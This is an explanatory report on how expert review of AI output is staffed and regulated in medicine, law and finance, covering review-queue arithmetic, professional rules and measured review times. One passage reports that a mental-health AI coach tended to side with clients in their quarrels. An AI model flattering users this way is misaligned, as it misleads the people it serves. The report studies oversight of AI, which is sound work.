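# How expert review of AI is staffed in medicine, law and finance

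## What is an AI review queue, and why is expert time its limit?

Hospitals, law firms, banks and insurers use AI systems to draft work that only trained staff used to produce, such as replies to patients, clinical notes, court filings, and recommendations on whether to grant a loan or pay for a scan. They often promise that a qualified person checks what the AI produces. The outputs waiting for that check make up a review queue. Software can add outputs at any hour for very little money, but only a doctor, lawyer, underwriter or similarly qualified person can review them, and that person usually already has a full-time job.

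### Three cases

A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply about adjusting her diet to the drug, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives this example in an account of research on patient portals, the secure websites where patients message their clinicians. The draft contained nothing absurd, so a hurried reader could easily approve it without noticing the missing question. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists using software that listens to a visit and drafts the note describe catching a cruder error. After a patient talked about past cancer treatment, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

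A lawyer checking an AI-drafted filing has to look for court decisions that do not exist. On 9 April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case with citations that an AI tool had made up. The firm trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" and had a separate process for reviewing citations. In a letter of apology, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), a partner admitted that the people preparing the motion did not follow the AI policy and that the citation review then missed the false citations, along with other errors that were apparently human. Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted them.

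The financial case comes from health insurance. American insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they decide before a treatment whether to pay for it. Christopher Lovejoy is a doctor turned engineer at Anterior, a company whose software reads medical records for insurers and recommends either approval or review by a clinician. In *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale*, Lovejoy (2025) describes a request for a neck scan. To apply the insurer's guideline, the AI had to determine whether an earlier brain scan was "suspicious" for multiple sclerosis. It answered yes and cited the right scan. The answer was wrong because the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis, and to a doctor "suspicious" implies an unconfirmed one. An underwriter, who decides whether a lender or insurer should take on a risk, would face the same difficulty with a loan recommendation that cites the correct bank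 statement but misreads it.

### Four ways to arrange the checking

Organisations can put the expert at different points in the process, and the choice fixes which errors the expert is able to stop.

| Arrangement | What the expert sees | Errors it can prevent | Errors it can only discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review of everything | Every output, before it takes effect | Any that the reviewer notices | None |
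| Retrospective review | Outputs that have already taken effect | Only repeats, if someone fixes the cause | Any that the reviewer notices |
| Escalation only | Outputs that the AI, a rule, a client or a colleague flags | Those in flagged cases, if the case waits | Those flagged too late |
| Sampled audit | A chosen share of outputs, usually afterwards | Only repeats, if someone fixes the cause | Those that the reviewer notices in the sample |

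Pre-release review, such as Sullivan & Cromwell's citation check, looks strongest in theory, but every case has to wait for the reviewer, and the reviewer stops only the errors he or she notices. The share of errors noticed, called the detection rate, can fall well below 100%.

After the errors came out, the firm did a retrospective review of its other filings in the same matter. It found no further AI errors, but it found clerical mistakes and a citation that confused two legal provisions. Those filings were already before the court, so the firm could only correct them. Correction is a fairly good remedy for a court filing, but there is no equivalent for a patient who has had an unnecessary biopsy.

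Escalation saves the most expert time, but it works only if the software flags the right cases. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, runs an AI coach that clients can talk to between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second language model reads each client message for signs such as suicidal thoughts. When the model detects a serious sign, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the treating therapist, who decides whether to restore access. If the model misses the sign, the coach carries on and no therapist gets an alert. The model can also raise false alarms. Clinicians found that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need.

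Anterior's basic design has this weakness only for approvals. A clinician sees any request the AI wrongly refers for review and can correct the error, but no one has to check a request it wrongly recommends approving. Anterior therefore added a second automated check that estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. This check can include an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Doubtful cases go to a more expensive model, an on-call clinician or the insurer's own staff.

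### Correcting a case and measuring a system

Review has two easily confused purposes. The first is to correct the case being reviewed, and the second is to find out how often the AI is wrong across all cases, including those nobody reviews. Lovejoy frames these as two questions: which cases should people review, and how did the system do on the rest?

Correcting errors and measuring the error rate call for different samples. Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI handles 10,000 cases a day and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Experts have time to read 500 cases, and they catch every error in the cases they read. In a random sample, where each case has a known probability of being picked, they should find about 10 errors, which gives a fair estimate of the true rate. In a targeted sample, made up of the cases that look riskiest, they might find 100. The targeted sample lets them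 correct ten times as many errors, but it can't be used by itself to measure the error rate. It would suggest a rate of 20%, and the experts would learn nothing about the other 100 errors, which are among the 9,500 cases that looked safe.

Published figures can mislead in this way. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician examined 100 AI-drafted replies from Stanford Health Care and found at least one error in 57 of them. The error rate for all drafts is probably lower, because the sample was deliberately split evenly between drafts that an automated checker had flagged and drafts it had passed, whereas the checker flagged only about a fifth of the wider set of 1,570 messages. Estimating the overall rate would require weighting the two groups by their real shares.

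Grow Therapy uses both kinds of sample. Its clinicians review safety events first, then oversample conversations that an LLM judge scored poorly or that ran unusually long, and add a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline. Scult and colleagues, a team of five that includes three company employees, report that this review showed the coach tended to side with clients in their quarrels with other people. No single alert would have revealed this habit, because each conversation can look kind and harmless on its own. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) describes the two purposes as intervention in escalated cases and supervision of a system's behaviour over time.

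### The staffing arithmetic

The hours a review queue needs depend on the number of cases, the coverage (the share of outputs that a qualified person checks) and the minutes each check takes.

**review hours = cases × coverage × minutes per case ÷ 60**

If the organisation knows how many reviews one person completes in a day, it can go straight to headcount:

**reviewers = cases per day × coverage ÷ reviews per person per day**

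Lovejoy gives an example using the second version, assuming that one clinician can do 100 reviews a day. The volumes are hypothetical, not Anterior's actual figures.

| Decisions per day | Coverage | Reviews per day | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 50 |

Fifty clinicians would have outnumbered Anterior's entire staff at the time. Cutting the share of cases reviewed from 50% to 5% brings the team back to five, but the next tenfold rise in volume means fifty are needed again. If the team stays at five, that share has to fall each time volume grows. Lovejoy reports that Anterior avoided this problem by using automated grades to choose the cases for review. He says fewer than ten clinical experts review tens of thousands of cases, while a competitor hired more than 800 nurses. The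 comparison is loose because he gives no period for the tens of thousands of cases and was presenting his own company's product.

The example also assumes that reviewers do nothing else. A hundred reviews in an eight-hour day leaves 4.8 minutes for each, without a break. If clinicians who see patients do the same work, and each has one hour a day of protected time (time set aside for reviewing, free of other duties), each can complete 12 or 13 reviews. The 500 daily reviews then require 40 clinicians instead of five, although the total time is still 40 hours.

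In medicine, AI produces enough drafts for review time to matter. Chen and colleagues collected 146,681 patient messages from about three months at Stanford, each with an AI draft and the reply a clinician eventually sent. Checking each draft for one minute would take about 2,445 hours, which is nearly five people working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks. At three minutes per draft, it would take 14 people. For visit notes, *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, cites a mean editing time of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. A doctor with 20 visits a day would spend an hour and a half editing at that rate.

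Minutes per case is the term in the formula that is hard to reduce. Faster software raises the number of cases but does little to help a person read a medical record faster. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe a similar imbalance in office work generally. Someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert who must vouch for it then spends hours reading and rewriting. By their account, the writer of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and AI has reversed the shares. These percentages are impressions from a panel discussion with people in industry.

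### Can the same person do the job and check the machine?

Some doctors think this arrangement is unsound. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that regulators and the World Health Organization recommend clinician approval of AI outputs as though clinicians had attention to spare. They imagine an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor defers to the tool, the patient may undergo needless and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrules it, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy, and risks liability if the tool proves right. They argue that developers have made doctors responsible for the software's safety, on the fragile assumption that people already short of time can also reliably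 catch its mistakes.

In their Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that review often shrinks to cursory approval. They attribute this partly to time pressure and partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

The natural reply is that checking a piece of work may still take less time than doing it. A doctor who had to write the note anyway comes out ahead if correcting a draft is quicker, and can do the supervising inside the time saved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives this reply a precise limit. Let a task take H minutes by hand, and let the assisted version take P minutes to specify, L minutes of waiting and V minutes to check. Then

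**speedup ≤ H ÷ (P + L + V)**

however good the AI is, because even a perfect draft needs the checking time. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. With an expert reviewing every output and redoing the failures, GPT-5 made the work 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, a saving of roughly 11% to 28% of the expert's time. Review time alone capped the gain at 3.6 times. Newer models than GPT-5 should fail less often and so come closer to that cap, but they cannot pass it unless the reviews themselves get shorter.

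So the reply holds for some work, but by a smaller margin than the software's speed suggests, and only if the checking is done. Lijo imagines two financial analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the figures with the company filings, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, so a manager who looked only at time would prefer this analyst, even though both wrong figures are still in the brief.

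It is less clear whether AI drafts save doctors time on patient messages. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth research, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that a doctor who must change 75% of a draft might do better to start from scratch. He guesses that the benefit is substantial only when edits fall below 30% of the text. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), compared drafts sentence by sentence with replies that clinicians had written. When three small models answered real patient messages with minimal instructions, on average only 7% of the draft content matched the clinician's reply. That exaggerates the editing needed, since a doctor may be happy to send a reply they would have worded differently, and larger models may do better. Even so,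 it suggests far more editing than Burdick's 30%.

The reply fails where the AI output is an extra task. The endocrinologist was going to examine the nodule anyway, so the flag saved no time to offset the time spent answering it. Even quick checks are sometimes skipped. In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (2025), in the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, a lawyer filed a brief at 11 p.m. on the day it was due without checking its citations, two of which did not exist. He blamed a three-day deadline and a busy schedule for not carefully reviewing the draft, which a paralegal had written. The judge thought generative AI was the most logical explanation for the false citations, though the lawyer said the paralegal had not used it. The judge wrote that checking them on the research service the lawyer already paid for would have taken "only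 a few minutes".

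## What must a professional check by law, and how thoroughly?

Professional rules usually make clear who is responsible for a piece of work but are vague about how closely that person must check it. In medicine, law and finance, most duties that apply to AI outputs specify the licence or rank a reviewer must hold. A few specify what share of cases must be reviewed, and hardly any set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per day. The main exception, which predates language models, is a US federal limit on how many Pap test slides one person may examine in a day when screening for cervical cancer. Regulators have had to decide how much a slide counts towards that limit when software has already picked out the suspicious cells.

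### Doctors

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024 their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should answer for any harm. Because the boards regulate doctors and not software, the whole duty falls on the doctor.

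Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document the reason. Toro-Tobon and colleagues complained that their imagined endocrinologist would have to justify overruling the software, but under the policy the endocrinologist would also need to justify agreeing with it.

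The FSMB would let doctors use AI models that are too complex for anyone to trace step by step, but it expects doctors to have a "reasonable interpretation" of how the software reached its output. This is a demanding standard for clinicians, because even the developers may not have such an interpretation. Doctors also remain responsible for reviewing records that AI has written. That duty has some force, because inadequate records were the basis for 6% of state medical boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

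Read literally, the policy calls for physicians to review every AI output, since failing to apply human judgement to "any output of AI" violates their duties. It sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many outputs one doctor may approve. It is guidance to the state boards, which decide for themselves what to enforce.

The usual justification for putting the duty on the doctor is that an order carries the physician's name and licence. Gallagher and Blakely (2026) say in an interview, *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI*, that the physician should therefore review the order and make the final click. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Sam Ashoo (2026) splits verification into three jobs: checking that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, checking that the AI interpreted them correctly, and checking that its conclusion follows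 and suits this patient. The first is quick, but the last can mean working out the answer again, in which case Ashoo asks why anyone would use the AI. A duty to apply "human judgement" doesn't specify how many of these jobs a doctor has to do for each output.

State medical boards may soon have to give more guidance on AI. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a workgroup to draft recommendations, with particular attention to AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). Utah is already going ahead with a pilot of AI prescription renewals, although its medical licensing board called for suspending it (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026).

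### Insurers that refuse to pay

The rules for health insurers are narrower and firmer. California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the individual circumstances.

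The law requires a qualified human to decide every denial, but it lets insurance staff without a clinical licence approve requests. Anterior's basic design has the same asymmetry. This makes sense if the main worry is patients going without care, but it doesn't protect a patient whose insurer wrongly approves a useless operation.

The statute sets deadlines that push reviewers to work quickly, but it sets no minimum review time. An insurer has five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for a claim after treatment. A 2025 bill to amend the same part of the law failed after a veto, according to CalMatters' *AB 512* (2025). The statute does make careless sign-off riskier for the individual reviewer, because a denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it.

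An earlier draft would have required a physician to "supervise the use of" AI tools that inform these decisions, but legislators removed the clause over concerns that it was ambiguous, according to LexBlog. It is also unclear whether the ban on AI "delay" applies when software doesn't deny a request but sends it to a clinician's review queue, where it may sit for four days.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a similar arrangement on 1 January 2026. In the WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), outside companies use AI to help review requests for selected services before Medicare pays. The Congressional Record (2026) describes it as a six-year test in six states. A licensed clinician must review every recommendation not to pay, using "standardized, transparent, and evidence-based procedures", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's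 *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025). Approvals again need no such review.

Two features of WISeR could weaken the clinician's check. First, the companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, so a clinician who overturns the software's recommendation to deny a request costs the employer money, although the law firm Mintz (2025) notes that payment also depends on performance measures. Second, the expected deadlines at launch were seven days for a standard decision and two for an urgent one, so a company short of reviewers would have to hire, approve more requests or shorten each review. The American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) warns of unintended consequences, despite the government's assurance that clinicians make the final decisions.

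Medicare's administrators considered exempting providers from WISeR's prior authorization if they got 90% of their requests approved during a trial period, and a February 2026 revision of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025) clarified the exemption programme. WISeR may end before its six years are up. Congress's audit office concluded in May 2026 that Congress could vote it down, and in July a Senate resolution to do so was pending while the model stayed in force, according to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026).

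### How Cigna's doctors signed in seconds

A doctor who is required to sign a decision may still review very little. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) at the insurer Cigna. Software compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis and flagged pairs that did not match the company's list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

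At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, so one doctor working full time could sign two months' worth in two and a half weeks. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 70 doctors over the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code matching, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that PxDx ran only after treatment, so it could not keep anyone from getting care. The last point is fair, but in the terms used for AI review, the doctor's signature was still a pre-release check on the denial, and a patient who had already had the test could be left with the bill.

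SB 1120 lists what a clinician must consider, which makes a 1.2-second signature hard to defend, because nobody can consider a medical history in that time. But the statute sets no minimum review time, so a regulator has to show that the review did not happen. ProPublica could show this because it had internal company records of how long the doctors took. It would be much harder to prove against an insurer that keeps no such records.

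### Lawyers

American lawyers work under state rules, most of which follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers in the firm follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to supervising assistants who are not lawyers, including outside services. Under the association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies both rules to generative AI, managers should have clear policies on its use, and supervisors should ensure that people are trained and follow those policies.

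Under the opinion, how much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer needs to review anything going to a court before filing it, including the legal analysis and the citations. For other work, the opinion allows something closer to sampling. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not necessarily read every contract if they have already read a smaller set, compared those contracts with the tool's summaries, and found the summaries accurate.

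That is a sensible way to save work, but it depends on the new contracts resembling the tested ones. The opinion gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. A lawyer who compared ten summaries and found no mistakes could easily have a tool that gets one in twenty wrong.

The false citations in *Davis* came from a paralegal's unchecked draft, which is close to the plainest failure Rule 5.3 can cover. Sullivan & Cromwell already had the kind of safeguards that Rule 5.1 would lead a careful firm to adopt, yet its filing still contained false citations. The "reasonable efforts" standard applies to the firm's system, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that anyone checked a particular page.

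### Brokers, mortgage lenders and banks

Finance rules more openly allow partial review. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms under federal supervision, requires each firm to have a registered principal review its securities transactions. A registered principal is a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam. For letters, emails and messages, FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to have procedures to identify certain subjects, such as customer complaints and instructions about money, but lets them decide how much of the rest to review based on the risks of their business. A principal can delegate the reading but stays responsible for it.

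The rule sets no required percentage or time limit for review. Its supplementary material does address the Cigna problem: "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Firms must also record who reviewed a message, when, and what they did about any serious issue. A busy supervisor can still read a message badly, but the records let an examiner identify who reviewed it.

Lenders that sell home loans to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, agree to follow its Selling Guide. The guide has long required quality-control staff to re-examine a random 10% of loans after closing, or a different number if a valid statistical method supports it. In September 2023 it added a monthly minimum for checks before the lender pays out, of 10% of the previous month's closings or 750 loans, whichever is fewer. These are contract terms, not statutes, but a lender that ignores them risks losing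 Fannie Mae as a buyer.

The required checks before funding are capped at 750 loans a month, so the largest lenders can check a smaller share of their loans. A lender closing 600 loans a month checks 60, or 10%. The cap takes effect at 7,500 loans, and a lender closing 20,000 may stop at 750, which is under 4%. The review team stays the same size while coverage falls, as in Lovejoy's arithmetic for insurance decisions. The random 10% sample taken after closing grows with volume, but those loans are checked after the borrower has received the money.

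Banks' own supervisors ask for experts to check a bank's models, but don't require anyone to read individual loan decisions. For 15 years the main guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on the risks of relying on statistical models. In April 2026 the three main bank regulators replaced it with new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), rescinded the older guidance for the national banks that the OCC oversees. The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", in which experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing criticise a model and get it changed. They test the model before use, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it.

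The new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts the memo recommending the loan. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to choose suitable controls for generative and agentic tools. The regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*.

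### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to oversee AI, but it barely specifies how much work this involves. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

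"Necessary support" could be read to include protected time, and a hospital or bank that gave its overseers none might struggle to show that it had complied. But the Act sets no hours or caseload limit, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to see any particular share of outputs. The exception is remote identification of people from faces or other bodily features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

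The list of high-risk uses includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not drafting a law firm's briefs. Neither article applies yet to high-risk uses. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives both dates.

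### Pap tests: a cap on the reviewer's day

In a Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Most slides are normal, the abnormal cells can be few, and a tired reader can miss them. The work resembles checking AI outputs that are nearly always right. American law accounts for the reader's fatigue, which none of the other rules do.

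| Rule | Who must review | Share of cases | Limit on time or workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical boards' AI policy | The physician using the AI | Every output | None |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Every denial, none of the approvals | Deadlines only |
| Medicare's WISeR | Licensed clinician | Every recommendation not to pay | Deadlines only |
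| Bar association's Opinion 512 | The lawyer using the AI | All court filings; otherwise depends on tool and task | None |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Registered principal or delegate | All transactions; a risk-based share of messages | None |
| Fannie Mae's Selling Guide | Lender's quality-control staff | Usually 10% after closing; 10% or 750 a month before funding | None per reviewer |
| US bank guidance on models | Independent experts | The model, not single cases | None |
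| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people with authority to override | Mostly unspecified | None |
| US cytology regulation | Cytotechnologist, then a supervisor or senior colleague for some | All slides once; at least 10% of negative Pap cases twice | 100 slides in no less than 8 hours |

Under the regulation, published in the online eCFR, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in any 24 hours, even by moving between laboratories. The 100 must take at least eight hours, which works out at 4.8 minutes each. For people who read slides for only part of the day, including full-time staff with other duties, the cap shrinks in proportion:

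**maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8**

Someone with two hours between other tasks may read up to 25 slides. Lovejoy's example has a clinician completing 100 AI reviews a day. In cytology, 100 slides a day happens to be the absolute maximum, and the regulation forbids using it as a performance target.

Most readers' limits should be lower. The laboratory's technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, sets a personal maximum for each reader based on how often that reader's findings prove correct, and reassesses it at least every six months. The laboratory must also record how many slides each reader examines and the hours spent on them. A comparable rule for AI review would require a hospital to use each doctor's error record to work out how many drafts that doctor could safely approve in an afternoon.

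As a second safeguard, a supervisor or experienced cytotechnologist must re-screen at least 10% of the Pap cases that cytotechnologists judged negative. The laboratory chooses cases at random from the whole caseload but must also include patients at higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Reviewers must finish before the laboratory reports the results for those cases, which lets them correct mistakes as well as count them. A supervisor separately confirms every slide that the first reader thought abnormal.

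California insurance law also concentrates qualified people on one kind of answer, but it leaves the other kind unchecked. In cytology, normal results are checked again too, because a missed cancer produces no complaint at the time. When a patient is later found to have a serious abnormality, federal regulations in the eCFR also require the laboratory to review that patient's normal slides from the previous five years, if it still has them, and tell the doctor about any discrepancy that affects current care.

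According to a historical account by Birdsong (2012), there was no robust data behind the cap when the rules were introduced in the early 1990s, only a clear need for some limit. New York is stricter. In proposed revisions to its laboratory standards, the state's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), sets a maximum of 80 Pap and other gynaecological slides a day.

### How much does a machine-assisted slide count?

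Semi-automated readers reached laboratories in 2003. The machine scans a slide and directs the cytotechnologist to selected fields of view, and if those look suspicious the person examines the whole slide. Laboratories counted this work in inconsistent ways. According to Gagnon (2012), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the agency that runs Medicare settled on one formula in 2010. A full manual review counts as one slide, a review of the selected fields counts as half, and a slide that gets both counts as one and a half:

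**0.5 × fields only + 1 × full review only + 1.5 × both ≤ 100**

In one worked example in FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a cytotechnologist reads 35 slides manually, 60 by viewing only selected fields, and 20 both ways. These 115 slides count as 95 toward the workload limit. Manually re-screening a colleague's negative slide counts as one slide, so checking other people's work uses up the same limit as doing one's own.

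Under this formula, the time a machine saves depends on how often the reader must still do a full review, and the same applies well beyond cytology. If the reader starts every slide with the machine's selection and has to examine a share *p* of them in full, each slide counts as 0.5 + *p* on average, and the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + *p*). That maximum is 200 slides if none need a full review, 166 if one in ten do, and 133 if one in four do. If half do, the maximum is 100, and the machine saves no reader time.

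Regulators have carried this rule over to modern AI. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* approves an AI system that picks out suspicious cells from a digital scan. It counts an AI-assisted case as half a slide, or as one and a half if the reader then examines the glass slide in full. FDA (2016) had already converted half a slide to 2.4 minutes, compared with 4.8 for a full review. At 2.4 minutes each, 200 AI-assisted cases would fill eight hours with no break.

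The evidence for the half-slide count is reasonable but thin. Twelve cytologists had median times of 46 to 148 seconds per case with the AI, so the typical case mostly fitted within the 144 seconds allowed, although some readers spent more than five minutes on their slowest cases. Readers called 8.3% of abnormal cases normal with the AI, slightly fewer than the 9.9% by hand, but they also raised more false alarms. The FDA found almost no relation between a reader's speed and accuracy, but with only twelve readers, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The readers also fitted the study around other work, and none of them read as many as 180 slides in a day.

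## How long does one review take, and what does it cost?

Outside cytology, professional rules rarely specify how many minutes to allow for a review, so each hospital, law firm or insurer has to estimate the time itself. Published times range from under a minute for reading a drafted message to about 11 minutes for checking a summary against a patient's record. Nearly all the good measurements come from medicine. Law has a few figures, mostly old or from software vendors, and finance has even fewer.

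### The cost of one case

Most of the cost is the reviewer's time. The reviewer has to read the output and the evidence behind it, and also open the record and remember who the patient, client or borrower is. If the reading takes three minutes and the rest takes two, a reviewer who costs $150 an hour adds $12.50 to each case.

Some cases cost more. Suppose one in ten goes to a second reviewer, who also spends five minutes on it. That adds $1.25 to the average. If one in five also needs a correction that takes four minutes, the average rises by another $2, to $15.75. Written out, with all times in minutes and both reviewers paid the same:

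**cost per case = hourly cost × (reading + context + correction share × correction time + second-review share × second-review time) ÷ 60**

Multiplying the result by coverage gives the cost per AI output. At 10% coverage, the $15.75 review adds about $1.58 to each output.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay in May 2024 at about $151,000 a year for lawyers and $80,000 for insurance underwriters. For physicians it reports only that the median was at least $239,200, because it does not publish higher medians. Over a 2,080-hour working year, these salaries come to about $73, $38 and at least $115 an hour. Benefits make up roughly 30% of what private American employers spend on staff, so dividing by 0.7 gives a fuller hourly cost of about $104 for a lawyer, $55 for an underwriter and at least $164 for a physician.

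These figures are still low because they leave out offices, liability insurance and the value of other work the reviewer could have done. Five minutes of a lawyer's time costs a firm about $9 in pay and benefits, but if the firm could have billed a client $400 an hour for that lawyer, it gives up $33 in fees.

### Patient messages take longer to read and less time to write

Medical record systems log when a doctor opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers can measure reading and writing time separately. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues did this for 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health in 2023 (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 2024). Of these, 52 volunteered to receive AI drafts, and the researchers randomly assigned them to start immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 continued without them.

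Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts raised reading time by about 22%. In the group that started immediately, the median rose from 26 seconds to 31. Writing time fell by about 6%, which could easily be due to chance, and replies grew 18% longer. The analysis counted every reply from doctors who had the feature, even if they ignored the draft, so reading time probably rose more for doctors who used one.

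*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined this more directly in a Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians could start from the AI draft or a blank page.

| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Draft, keeping a fair amount of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
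| Draft, discarding nearly all of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

These are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third. A useful draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading, and the totals did not differ significantly. At $164 an hour, the four-second gap between the totals is worth 18 cents. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, presumably when it looked good, which should have biased the comparison in the drafts' favor.

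Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages that took more than ten minutes to read or six minutes to write, because the clinician had probably been interrupted or was doing something else. That is reasonable for comparing editing a draft with writing from scratch, but less suitable for budgeting, because it removes some of the cases in which a busy doctor has to return to a message and work out again what it was about.

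Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and output from newer models should need less rewriting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Time savings were inconsistent in the studies that measured them, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

*AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, 2026) describes a brain MRI study in which AI help cut the first reading from 61 seconds to 53, but editing took longer when the AI drafted the report's conclusion. The study comes from a review of 101 papers on AI and medical imaging, and the reviewers judged none of the papers to be at low risk of bias.

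### Visit notes save about a minute

Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per visit for DAX Copilot, its software for drafting notes from recorded conversations. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this claim with two studies that found savings of less than a minute, one of DAX and one of a competitor, Abridge. Three other sources give somewhat similar results: *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, which relays a study by Rotenstein and colleagues at five American institutions.

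| Setting | Comparison | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
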